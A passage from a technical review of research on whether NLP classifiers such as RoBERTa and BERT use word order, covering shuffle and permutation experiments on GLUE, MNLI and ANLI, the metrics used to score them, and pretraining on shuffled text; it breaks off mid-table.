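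This is stronger evidence of insensitivity than the shuffles provide, at least on the paired tasks. In a film review, swapping two nouns seldom changes the verdict. But some swaps don't change the meaning, such as swapping nouns joined by "and". Readers also repair implausible sentences without noticing, and earlier research that Pham and colleagues cite found that people overlook word order when one reading is much more plausible. Nobody managed missions called Phillips, so a charitable reader might repair the sentence and give RoBERTa's answer. A cleaner test needs swapped sentences that also make sense, like the PAWS questions about flights from New York to Florida and from Florida to New York.

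### The cues behind the answers

Pham and colleagues used LIME to find out what the classifiers relied on. LIME blanks out random subsets of an input's words, records how the probability of the predicted label changes, and gives each word a score between −1 and 1 for how much it supports the label. They compared RoBERTa's scores before and after shuffling on 100 examples per task. The average importance of a word fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks, where a word's importance barely depended on the words around it.

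They drew these 100 examples from those that kept their label through all five shuffles, which made up between 62.5% and 79.6% of the examples, depending on the task. So the result describes examples that can be classified from individual words, and the remaining examples may be quite different.

In SST-2, 523 of RoBERTa's 804 test reviews kept their label in all five shuffles. For each of these, Pham and colleagues looked up the word with the highest LIME score in a published list of about 6,800 positive and negative words, and found 300 of the 523. All 174 reviews with a positive top word were positive, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative. From this they estimate that a single word is enough to predict at least 60% of the SST-2 labels.

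The 293 matches are 36% of the 804 reviews, and the 60% estimate assumes that words missing from the list behave like those on it. A larger dictionary raises the matches to 46% but weakens the link for positive words from 100% to 86%. The test is also somewhat circular, because LIME picks the word that most supports the answer the classifier has already given. A program without the classifier would have to find the decisive word itself, even in reviews that praise one thing and criticize another. Still, the experiment shows that RoBERTa's predictions usually depend on words with the matching sentiment.

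For tasks with two texts, the likely cue is the words they share. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, which set how much each token draws on every other token. Pham and colleagues took the QNLI examples where the answer was yes and shuffling never changed the model's label. In each, they looked for a head whose three strongest links from the question to the passage joined words with nearly the same spelling, such as "manage" and "managed". They found one in 1,590 of 1,776 examples, and in 1,453 of those the same head also linked matching words when the question was in its normal order. Only 15 heads were involved, and the nine in the first three layers accounted for 92% of the matching.

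Three heads did 87% of this matching on QNLI, and heads in the same three positions did between 76% and 89% of it on QQP, RTE and MRPC. The four classifiers started from the same pretrained model but were trained on different examples, so the matching ability almost certainly comes from pretraining. This supports the suggestion that BERT handled Wu and colleagues' coded text partly by spotting repeated tokens.

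Switching off the 15 heads cut QNLI accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. Accuracy fell most on the examples where the passage doesn't answer the question. It was about 91% on the examples where the passage does answer the question and 77.9% on an equal mixture of both labels, which implies roughly 65% where it doesn't. If the classifier simply treated shared words as evidence for yes, switching off the heads that detect them should mainly have reduced accuracy on the yes examples. It seems instead to lean towards yes by default and use these heads to detect that a match is missing. Part of the drop may have nothing to do with matching, though, because the heads are all in the first seven of the twelve layers, and any damage there spreads to the layers above.

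### Extra practice on word order

If classifiers ignore word order because their training doesn't reward using it, training that rewards it might improve them. Pham and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell real sentences from copies with two random words swapped, using sentences from each task's own training set. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new sentences. The researchers then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on the task as usual.

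The sensitivity scores rose on all five tasks, from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE, for instance, and from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI. The accuracy gains were tiny:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With word-order practice first (average of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 72.20 | 73.21 |
| QNLI | 92.57 | 92.71 |
| QQP | 91.12 | 91.19 |
| MRPC | 87.25 | 87.31 |
| SST-2 | 94.50 | 94.22 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 80.62 | 80.75 |

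Pham and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the best single runs look better, with 74.73 on RTE and 81.08 on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage. But RTE's test portion has only 277 examples, so a gain of one point is about three examples. More telling, sensitivity to word order rose by 50% to 100% without making any clear difference to the scores. The scores can't show whether the tasks rarely need word order or the classifiers learned to react to unusual order without learning to use normal order to work out meaning.

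### Nine ways to make an input meaningless

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, compared nine ways to corrupt an input. Three reorder the words at random, alphabetically or backwards. A fourth replaces the second text of a pair with a copy of the first whose words are sorted alphabetically. Four more use the classifier's gradients to find which words affect its output most. They drop the least important words, replace them with random words, replace them with repeats of an important word, or reduce the second text to a single important word from the first. The ninth uses a statistical translation program to string together phrases that tend to go with the other text.

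Gupta and colleagues had three crowd workers judge whether each altered sentence was meaningful and took the majority view. The workers judged about 94% of the sentences altered using gradients to be meaningless, and about 80% of those from the translation program. The researchers then measured agreement, the share of examples on which RoBERTa gave the same label before and after the change.

| Change to the input | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
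|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79.4% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Alphabetical order | 79.1% | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Reverse order | 76.9% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Least important words dropped | 69.4% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Least important words replaced at random | 63.0% | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| Output of the translation program | 57.0% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

MNLI has three labels, so its 79.4% is further above chance than the same figure would be on a two-label task. It gives a sensitivity score of 0.31, about the same as SST-2's. The QQP figure is closer to chance than it looks, because Gupta and colleagues did not balance the labels and about 63% of QQP pairs are not duplicates. A classifier that sensibly labelled every altered pair as not duplicate would still match its original predictions well over half the time.

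Changing which words were present hurt performance more than changing their order, even though the altered words were unimportant according to the classifier's gradients. The 2026 reasoning models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* showed the same pattern, with figures of 62% to 90% for shuffled words and at most 2.7% for random ones.

The strangest results came from the single-word test, in which RoBERTa labelled one word copied from a news sentence as a paraphrase of the whole sentence in every MRPC example. It also labelled 80.4% of the MNLI premises as entailing one of their own words. People would not call the first a paraphrase or the second an inference, so word overlap alone must be enough to trigger those labels.

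RoBERTa also gave its chosen labels high probabilities, averaging 94.6% on the altered MNLI inputs and 99.1% on the altered film reviews. These figures are less damning than they look, because RoBERTa was overconfident on ordinary MNLI sentences too, where the average was 98.3% but only 87.3% of the answers were right. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods of bringing probabilities into line with accuracy. All three worked on ordinary text, but agreement on reordered MNLI inputs stayed above 80%.

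They then asked crowd workers to reconstruct and label 450 altered inference pairs. The workers chose the right label 35% of the time, against 77% for unaltered pairs and about 33% for guessing among the three labels. This weakens the defence that anyone would give a jumbled input its original label. But the altered pairs came from all the transformations, including ones that removed or replaced words. The workers' 77% on unaltered pairs was also ten points below RoBERTa's accuracy, which suggests that some of them were not trying very hard. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well attentive people classify reviews that are only shuffled.

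Other networks did no better. On MNLI, eleven models had average agreement of 67% to 76% across the transformations. They included BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes, BART (whose pretraining involved putting shuffled sentences back in order), and two LSTM-based systems that read words in sequence. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept their original predictions slightly more often than the smaller ones, so size did not help.

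### Giving the classifier a way to refuse

Gupta and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa reject nonsense. Simply treating a low-confidence answer as a rejection worked badly. It caught 58% of the altered MNLI inputs, and accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 87.3% to 83.4%. Adding "invalid" as an extra label, with altered sentences as training examples, worked much better:

| Task | Accuracy on ordinary text, standard classifier | Accuracy on ordinary text, with "invalid" label | Altered inputs it rejected |
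|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 85.4% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 90.9% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| QQP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| MRPC | 89.5% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

Performance fell by between zero and about two points. Training on one kind of alteration also helped RoBERTa reject others, so it was not just memorising what one kind looks like.

This matches what Taware and colleagues found when they gave BERT a class for shuffled text, and extends their finding to other tasks and other kinds of damaged text. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) also uses shuffled film reviews, which a system may either classify from the words alone or decline to classify.

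### Classifiers trained on scrambled text

Training a classifier on shuffled sentences, rather than the ordinary ones used so far, shows how much of the task can be learned without word order. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on normal text. It scored 84.6% on MNLI, compared with 87.3% after normal training, and 92.0% on SST-2, compared with 94.0%. They conclude that the classifiers do not use the kind of evidence a person would. But the test sentences were in normal order, so the model could still use whatever it had learned about such sentences in pretraining.

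Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, closed that gap by shuffling the test sentences as well. They removed punctuation and capitalization and reshuffled each training sentence on every pass through the data, so that BERT never had a stable order to learn. The scores are accuracy on GLUE's test sets, except for CoLA, which uses the Matthews correlation. The last column is retention, calculated from the accuracy a system could reach without looking at the text.

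| Task | BERT, normal order | BERT, shuffled in training and testing | Average of GloVe vectors | BERT's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 94% |
| MNLI | 84.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 | 91% |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 | 89% |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 86% |
| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 57% |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 49% |
| CoLA | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 28% |

On the four largest datasets, BERT does nearly as well with a bag of words as with sentences. The most important exception is SST-2, where people most readily credit keywords for a model's success. RoBERTa's accuracy there fell from 95.8% to 85.5% with a bag of words, which more than tripled its errors. Keywords get a classifier to about 86%, and most of the improvement beyond that has needed more than keywords.

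The shuffled BERT and the average of GloVe vectors had the same information about each test sentence, yet BERT was 24 points better on MNLI. Much of what pretraining adds there therefore does not depend on the order of the input. Part of the reason may be that shuffling changes BERT's internal processing less than one might expect. Hessel and Schofield compared the vectors that pretrained BERT computes for each word in 800 sentences before and after shuffling. In every layer, they could match a word to the same word in the shuffled sentence at least roughly sixteen times as often as chance, though the later layers were more sensitive to order.

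*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* reports that RoBERTa scores 68.1% on shuffled MNLI sentences after fine-tuning on normal sentences, and 80.0% after fine-tuning on shuffled ones. These results complete the comparison across all four combinations of normal and shuffled text for fine-tuning and testing.

| Fine-tuning sentences | Test sentences | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
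| Normal | Normal | 87.3% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 84.6% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 80.0% to 81.1% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 68.1% |

The figures come from three groups with slightly different networks, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the large gaps are. A normally trained classifier loses about 19 points when only the test sentences are shuffled, and training on shuffled text recovers about 12 of them. Most of the loss therefore comes from the unfamiliar form of the input, and only six or seven points come from information that the shuffle removed. An ordinary MNLI classifier's accuracy depends heavily on normal word order, so it is not a bag-of-words model. But a bag of words, interpreted by a pretrained network, would have been enough to predict most of the labels.

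That is useful for archives that can release only word counts for copyright or privacy reasons, the case Hessel and Schofield had in mind. On a dataset of offensive social media posts, BERT trained on shuffled words had an F1 score of 83.4, compared with 84.1 for BERT trained on the full text. On medical transcripts averaging 578 words, the shuffled version scored higher than the full-text version (34.3% to 30.1%), and a plain average of pretrained word vectors scored higher than both (39.4%).

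GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set, which tests particular features of language, shows most clearly what BERT loses without word order. On double negation, such as the sentence about never having seen a hummingbird not flying, the Matthews score (times 100) fell from 31.7 to −4.3. On quantifiers such as "all" and "some", it fell from 61.8 to 46.1. On predicate-argument structure, which covers who did what to whom, it barely changed, from 39.2 to 39.1. Word order should matter most on these last items, so either they contain other cues or BERT made little use of the order even when the sentences were intact. A score of 39 is low enough for the second explanation to be possible.

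## Permuted sentences in natural language inference

A classifier that keeps its label for a shuffled film review may be doing nothing wrong, because the review still contains its keywords. Keeping the label is harder to justify in inference, because whether one sentence follows from another depends on the claim each makes, and a scrambled sentence arguably makes none. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested only this task. They shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis, whereas Pham and colleagues always left one text of a pair intact.

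In one example, the premise "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor" becomes "his at and metaphor the of were He operating associates n't level". The hypothesis, which is almost the same sentence without the negation, is shuffled separately. RoBERTa-large labels both the original and the scrambled pair a contradiction. The scrambled premise still contains "n't" and the scrambled hypothesis does not, and this difference may be enough for the classifier to predict contradiction.

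Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on ordinary MNLI sentences and then made 100 permutations of every test pair, in which no word could stay in its original position. They dropped pairs containing a sentence of fewer than six tokens, because very short sentences have fewer than 100 such orders. This removed about a third of the MNLI development set and more than 60% of SNLI's, so the results cover only longer sentences.

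### Three hypothetical readers

To judge the classifiers, Sinha and colleagues describe three readers that would each respond to scrambled pairs in a systematic way.

The always-neutral reader follows formal semantics, in which understanding a sentence means knowing the conditions under which it would be true. A scrambled sentence has no such conditions, so nothing can follow from it or conflict with it, and the reader labels every permuted pair "neutral". The guessing reader tries and fails to make sense of the scrambled text, then picks each of the three labels a third of the time. The order-blind reader treats each sentence as a bag of words. It gives a permuted pair the same label as the original, so its accuracy on scrambled text cannot exceed its accuracy on normal text.

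*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* argues against labeling every scrambled hypothesis neutral. On this view, none of the three labels fits, because a scrambled hypothesis is not a sentence, and even "neutral" applies only to sentences that the premise leaves open. The objection seems right, but a three-label classifier has to choose a label, and "neutral" is the least committal.

### The permutation acceptance measures

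All of the measures start from the share of a pair's permutations that the classifier labels correctly:

Pr(i) = (permutations of pair i given the correct label) / (all permutations of pair i)

Ω(x) = share of test pairs with Pr(i) greater than x

Maximum accuracy, Ω_max, is the share of pairs for which the classifier labels at least one permutation correctly. Random-baseline accuracy, Ω_rand, is the share for which it labels more than a third of the permutations correctly. P^c is the average of Pr(i) over the pairs that the classifier labels correctly in normal order. P^f is the average of Pr(i) over the "flipped" pairs, which the classifier labels incorrectly in normal order but correctly in at least one permutation.

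Take an invented test set of five pairs with ten permutations each:

| Pair | Classifier's label in normal order | Permutations labelled correctly | Pr(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| 2 | right | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 3 | right | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 4 | wrong | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 5 | wrong | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Ordinary accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Four pairs have at least one correct permutation, so maximum accuracy is 80%. Pairs 1, 2 and 4 have more than one third of their permutations classified correctly, so random-baseline accuracy is 60%. P^c is (100 + 70 + 10)/3 = 60%. P^f is 40%, from pair 4 alone, because no permutation of pair 5 was classified correctly.

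By maximum accuracy, this classifier does better on scrambled text (80%) than on normal text (60%), but it labelled only 22 of the 50 scrambled pairs (44%) correctly.

### What the 98.7% is worth

RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6% of the MNLI pairs correctly in normal word order. For 98.7% of the pairs, it labelled at least one of the 100 permutations correctly. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the 98.7% as an increase over the best ordinary accuracy, obtained just by reordering the words.

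Guessing at random among the three labels would beat RoBERTa's maximum accuracy of 98.7%. The chance of missing the right label 100 times in a row is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in 10^18, so a guesser's maximum accuracy would be 100% on a test set of any practical size. Eleven permutations per pair would be enough for a guesser to pass 98.7%. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure tends to 100% as the number of permutations grows, and they point out that picking the successful permutation requires knowing the right answer in advance. The other 1.3% of pairs are more interesting, because RoBERTa gave a wrong label to all 100 permutations of each.

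The other measures distinguish the readers much better. The table's figures for the three hypothetical readers follow from the definitions if the three labels are equally common.

| Reader | Accuracy on all permuted pairs | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 33% | 33% | 33% | about 33% |
| Guessing | 33% | 100% | a little under 50% | 33% |
| Order-blind, 90.6% right in normal order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
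| RoBERTa-large | about 67% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |

Sinha and colleagues don't report RoBERTa's accuracy on all permuted pairs, but it works out to about 67% from their figures. RoBERTa gets 90.6% of the original pairs right and, on average, 70.7% of the permutations of those pairs, which contributes 64 points. The pairs it originally got wrong contribute about 3 more. The total is close to the 68.1% that *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* reports for RoBERTa on shuffled MNLI. So shuffling lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by more than 20 points.

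P^c matters most. It is the same as the same-label rate in the basic shuffle test, and a classifier that guessed, or that gave every scrambled pair the same label, would score about a third. RoBERTa's 70.7% gives a word-order sensitivity of (100 − 70.7)/(100 − 33.3) = 0.44. Shuffling the hypothesis alone gave roughly 0.31, and it makes sense that scrambling the premise as well has a larger effect. RoBERTa falls about midway between a classifier that guesses and a bag-of-words model, slightly nearer the latter.

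P^f is much weaker evidence. RoBERTa's value is 38.3%, five points above chance. Any classifier whose predictions vary between labels will produce many flips in 100 attempts, even though it looks strange when a classifier fails on a sentence and then succeeds on its scrambled version.

Sinha and colleagues offer two further checks against guessing. They count the pairs for which a classifier labelled all 100 permutations correctly, and on MNLI and SNLI this was more than 10% of pairs for every classifier. Random guessing would essentially never label all 100 permutations of a pair correctly, but a classifier that always answered "neutral" would do so for a third of the pairs, so this count should be read together with P^c.

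The other check uses entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels:

H = −Σ p(label) · ln p(label)

The entropy of a model's predicted probabilities over the three labels is ln 3, or 1.10, when each label gets a third, and about 0.11 when one label gets 98% and the others get 1% each. The transformers' entropy was low on the permuted MNLI and SNLI pairs that they labelled correctly, and BART's was the lowest. This rules out an unsure classifier whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the answers are informed. RoBERTa was already overconfident on ordinary MNLI sentences, and a network can be very confident in an arbitrary label.

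### Older networks and their word vectors

Sinha and colleagues also tested three pre-transformer networks. InferSent and the BiLSTM are LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions, and the ConvNet is a CNN with several layers. The figures are for MNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data. The last column is again calculated from the others, with a range where the published figures don't give an exact value.

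| Classifier | Normal order | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f | Accuracy on all permuted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% | 67–68% |
| BART-large | 90.2% | 98.9% | 78.4% | 68.9% | 39.3% | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 34.3% | 68–69% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 84.2% | 35.9% | 64–68% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 92.5% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 35.1% | 62–65% |
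| ConvNet | 63.1% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 34.0% | 59–61% |

The older networks behave more like bag-of-words models, with P^c between 77% and 84%, compared with about 70% for the two large transformers. This fits the results on film reviews and questions, where the weaker classifiers changed their answers least.

The last column is more surprising. RoBERTa-large leads InferSent by 25 points on sentences in normal order but by at most four on scrambled ones. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, does at least as well as RoBERTa on the scrambled sentences. So nearly all of the large transformers' advantage on this task depends on receiving text in its normal form. That advantage need not come from grammar, since much of RoBERTa's drop on shuffled text is due to the unfamiliar input.

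Sinha and colleagues ran the three older networks with the InferSent code from *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017), in which every network takes pretrained GloVe vectors as fixed inputs. Unless Sinha and colleagues changed this setting, the three networks were partly pretrained, and the table has no case without pretraining.

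InferSent's design probably explains its high P^c. After the LSTM reads a sentence, the network keeps only the largest value in each dimension of the LSTM's output across all positions, so a strong signal from "never" reaches the classifier wherever the word appears.

### Harder pairs and Chinese

Sinha and colleagues also tested the MNLI classifiers on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, in three rounds of rising difficulty. In the first round, RoBERTa-large labelled 45.6% of pairs correctly in normal order, and its maximum accuracy was 89.7%. Sinha and colleagues present this as a drastic gain in generalisation from reordering the words, but this is the weakest of their claims. RoBERTa's P^c was 39.2%, and its Ω_rand was 36.4%, which is lower than random guessing would give. Its accuracy over all permuted pairs works out at between 30% and 33%, so it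 did no better than guessing once the words were scrambled.

This contrast between MNLI and ANLI persists in large language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that four open-weight models keep 32% to 52% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI when the words are in random order, but at most 27% on any round of ANLI. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI, kept about 59% by the calculation above.

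Classifiers trained on shuffled MNLI and tested on normal sentences show a similar split. Compared with normal training, shuffled training lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 90.6% to 87.7% on MNLI, but from 45.6% to 36.7% on the first round of ANLI. BART's accuracy on that round fell from 45.5% to 33.6%, which is about chance. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa was below chance even after normal training, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose.

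Results in Chinese were nearly the same as in English, so English grammar is not the reason these classifiers tolerate scrambling. On OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, RoBERTa-large trained on Chinese pairs scored 78.4% in normal order, with a P^c of 72.6% and a P^f of 33.9%. The three older networks had P^c values between 70% and 81%.

### Two experts on scrambled pairs

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 permuted MNLI pairs to two specialists in inference, one of them a linguist. RoBERTa-large had originally labelled half of them correctly and half wrongly.

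| | All 200 pairs | Pairs RoBERTa first got right | Pairs RoBERTa first got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 58.1% | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| Expert Y | 37.8% | 41.1% | 34.9% |

They conclude that people do much worse than RoBERTa on this task. But they chose only permutations that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so it was bound to score 100% on these 200. A fairer benchmark is RoBERTa's average over all permutations of such a half-and-half mixture, which from P^c and P^f is (70.7 + 38.3)/2, or about 55%. Expert X did slightly better than that and expert Y much worse. Even this comparison is rough, since permutations that RoBERTa labels correctly may also be easier for people.

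The gap between the two experts is the most useful result. Y's score is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, as is the 35% that crowd workers scored on the altered pairs in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*. X correctly labeled the scrambled versions of more than half of the pairs that RoBERTa had misclassified in normal order. A determined reader can evidently recover a good deal from a scrambled pair, but two experts are too few to show how much is typical. Neither expert came near the roughly 92% that people reach on normal MNLI pairs.

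### Neighbouring words

Some permutations leave a few words beside their original neighbours by chance. Sinha and colleagues measured this with BLEU-2, a score based on how many two-word sequences the permuted sentence shares with the original. The classifiers gave the correct label more often when more of these sequences survived. The researchers also joined 25%, 50% or 75% of a sentence's words before shuffling, and acceptance rose linearly with the overlap.

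Preserved neighbours can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers still labelled about 66% of the permutations correctly in the lowest band of overlap, from 0 to 0.15. Sinha and colleagues therefore looked at a more abstract kind of neighbourhood. For each word, they recorded which parts of speech usually stand near it in the MNLI training data. They then compared the k most common ones with those found near the word in a given sentence:

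β = (number of parts of speech on both lists) / k

If k is 4 and three of the four match, β is 0.75. A sentence's signature is the average β of its words, and the permuted sentence's signature divided by the original's measures how normal the new neighbourhoods are. A permutation that puts "the" before a noun scores higher than one that puts it before a verb, even if it is the wrong noun.

For RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT, acceptance rose with this ratio, while for the three older networks it stayed flat or fell. Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers partly rebuild a sentence using learned information about which words tend to occur near each other. This would agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa is more stable on sentences whose order is easy to restore. But the evidence is only a correlation. A permutation with normal-looking neighbourhoods also resembles the training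 text more closely, and a classifier might do better on it for that reason, without rebuilding the sentence.

### Training for maximum entropy

An ideal classifier, Sinha and colleagues argue, would have no preference among the labels for a scrambled pair. They fine-tuned RoBERTa again with one permuted copy of every training pair and a second term in the loss:

loss = −log p(correct label | normal pair) − H(labels | permuted pair)

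Minimizing the loss pushes the classifier towards the correct label on normal pairs and towards equal probabilities on scrambled ones. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs rose from 90.5% to 90.8%, while maximum accuracy fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. On SNLI and all three rounds of ANLI, maximum accuracy was within half a point of one third.

The remaining third is probably the lowest achievable value, although Sinha and colleagues hoped for a value near zero and saw room for improvement. A classifier that picked labels at random for scrambled pairs would have a maximum accuracy of 100%, so the retrained RoBERTa must be giving nearly every permutation the same label, which is correct for a third of the pairs. Because the label probabilities are almost equal, a tiny constant bias decides the answer. The model in effect behaves like the always-neutral reader, although its constant label need not be "neutral".

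*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* reports a similar remedy, which combines an entropy term with a rule that rejects inputs when the classifier's top probability is low. Together they caught 89.2% of the altered MNLI inputs, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 87.3% to 86.1%. Both remedies, like the extra "invalid" label, teach a classifier to recognise scrambled text but do not reward it for using word order on well-formed pairs.

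### Local and global order

The link between acceptance and preserved neighbours raises the possibility that classifiers need some kinds of order much more than others. Clouâtre and colleagues tested this on GLUE by separating how far the characters of a text move from how many of them lose their neighbours. Distance, or global order, is the index displacement count:

IDC = (1/k²) · Σ |new position − old position|

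where k is the number of characters and the sum runs over all of them. Reversing "abcd" moves the letters by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places, so IDC is 8/16 = 0.5, the maximum. The measure of local order, chrF-2, is roughly the share of neighbouring character pairs that survive the change. Their example sentence is "The scholar is typesetting."

| Change | Result | chrF-2 (local order kept) | IDC (distance moved) |
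|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Runs of word pieces shuffled | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Neighbouring letters flipped | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Over 49 changes of these kinds, GLUE scores followed chrF-2 closely and IDC only weakly. Shuffling all of a text's word pieces lowered scores about as much as flipping neighbouring letters 10% of the time, although the flips move almost nothing. Measured by chrF-2, the permutations in *UnNatural Language Inference* are mild, because they move whole words and leave nearly every letter beside its old neighbours.

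Clouâtre and colleagues explain that local order turns characters into words, and that most GLUE tasks depend more on which words are present than on how they are arranged. Their result is therefore as much about spelling as about syntax. Flipping letters also breaks words into fragments that are rare in pretraining data, so the drop in performance could come from losing the vocabulary. To check, they trained a CNN and a BiLSTM that read single characters, and fine-tuned CharBERT, which reads both characters and word pieces. Performance still followed chrF-2 in all three.

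The pattern extends beyond English. In a follow-up, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (*Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, 2022) fine-tuned three multilingual models on English versions of the tasks and tested them on altered text in other languages, over 120 in all. Most of the languages came from a sentence-matching task that needed no fine-tuning. Local order again predicted performance better than distance, with two exceptions. On PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the PAWS paraphrase pairs, moving words greatly reduced performance even when the words themselves stayed intact. In languages written with Chinese characters, damage to local order mattered less, because a single character can mean "water" and shuffling cannot break it up as it can turn "water" into "rtawe".

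*Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* (2022) uses the measure to detect languages that multilingual models do not understand. Average scores fell almost linearly as local order disappeared, but some languages showed little sensitivity, and the models did not do much better than chance at inference in any of those. Low sensitivity therefore indicated that a model did not understand the language, though high sensitivity did not guarantee a good score.

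## Pretraining on text with the word order removed

Every pretrained classifier in the experiments so far was pretrained on ordinary English, including the BERT that Hessel and Schofield fine-tuned and tested on shuffled text. That model's high scores could mean that the GLUE tasks require little grammar, or that grammar learned in pretraining helped it interpret the shuffled text. Shuffling the pretraining text as well rules out the second explanation.

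A team at Facebook AI Research and McGill University pretrained models on shuffled text for *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. The distributional hypothesis is the old idea in linguistics that the words around a word reveal its meaning. Shuffling a sentence keeps much of that information, since the same words still appear together, but destroys most of the grammar, which English marks mainly by word order.

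### The pretraining conditions

All the models use the RoBERTa-base architecture, with twelve layers and 125 million parameters. They were pretrained on 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia, a tenth of the released RoBERTa's training data, so their scores are not comparable with published RoBERTa scores. Each condition had three models, each pretrained on 64 GPUs for up to three days.

The control copies were trained on the original text. For the main comparison, a program shuffled the words of each sentence once, moving every word from its original position. A network trained on the shuffled text can still learn that "patient" often appears in the same sentence as "doctor", but it should not be able to learn that the noun before a verb is usually the subject.

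Three milder versions kept random runs of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled these runs with the leftover words. This preserved short phrases but not how they combine. A harsher version shuffled words across passages of up to 512 tokens. This mixed sentences together, so the network could learn which words share a passage but not which share a sentence.

The team also generated text by drawing words at random, each as often as it occurs in the real corpus, so that a network could learn how common each word is but not which words go together. Other copies of the model were trained on natural text but had no position embeddings in either pretraining or fine-tuning. The last baseline had no pretraining and started fine-tuning from random weights.

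The team then fine-tuned every copy on unshuffled examples. The table gives accuracy, except for CoLA, where it gives the Matthews correlation (times 100) and the standard deviation across runs. The PAWS pairs here come from Wikipedia, not Quora.

| Pretraining | QNLI | RTE | PAWS | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 92.5 | 73.6 | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.5 ± 21 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 91.7 | 70.9 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 35.3 ± 32 |
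| Runs of three words shuffled | 91.6 | 69.8 | 94.0 | 83.8 | 40.8 ± 23 |
| Runs of two words shuffled | 90.5 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 50.8 ± 6 |
| Single words shuffled | 89.1 | 68.5 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 31.1 ± 10 |
| Words shuffled across 512 tokens | 85.0 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 12.5 ± 6 |
| Natural text, no position embeddings | 77.6 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 2.4 ± 3 |
| Random words | 66.9 | 53.7 | 58.6 | 71.9 | 0.9 ± 2 |
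| None (random weights) | 62.2 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 65.7 | 8.1 ± 2 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words within every pretraining sentence lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average, while pretraining on random words lowered it by 18. The most surprising result was on PAWS, a dataset designed so that word matching fails, where the models pretrained on shuffled sentences scored within five points of the control.

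The copies without position embeddings did badly even though they were given real sentences. One reason is that a network without positions has no information about which words share a sentence in passages of up to 512 tokens. It also has to make the same prediction for every blank in a passage, because identical blank markers without positions get identical vectors. This condition therefore removes more than word order, and its scores are weak evidence of how well a good bag-of-words model could do.

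### How much of pretraining's gain survives

A gap of three points could be large or small, depending on how much pretraining was worth on the task in the first place. The baseline with random weights makes it possible to work that out:

share surviving = (shuffled − random weights) / (natural − random weights)

On QNLI this gives (89.05 − 62.17) / (92.45 − 62.17) = 89%. The results for the other tasks scored by accuracy follow, with the passage-wide shuffle for comparison.

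| Task | Words shuffled within sentences | Words shuffled across 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
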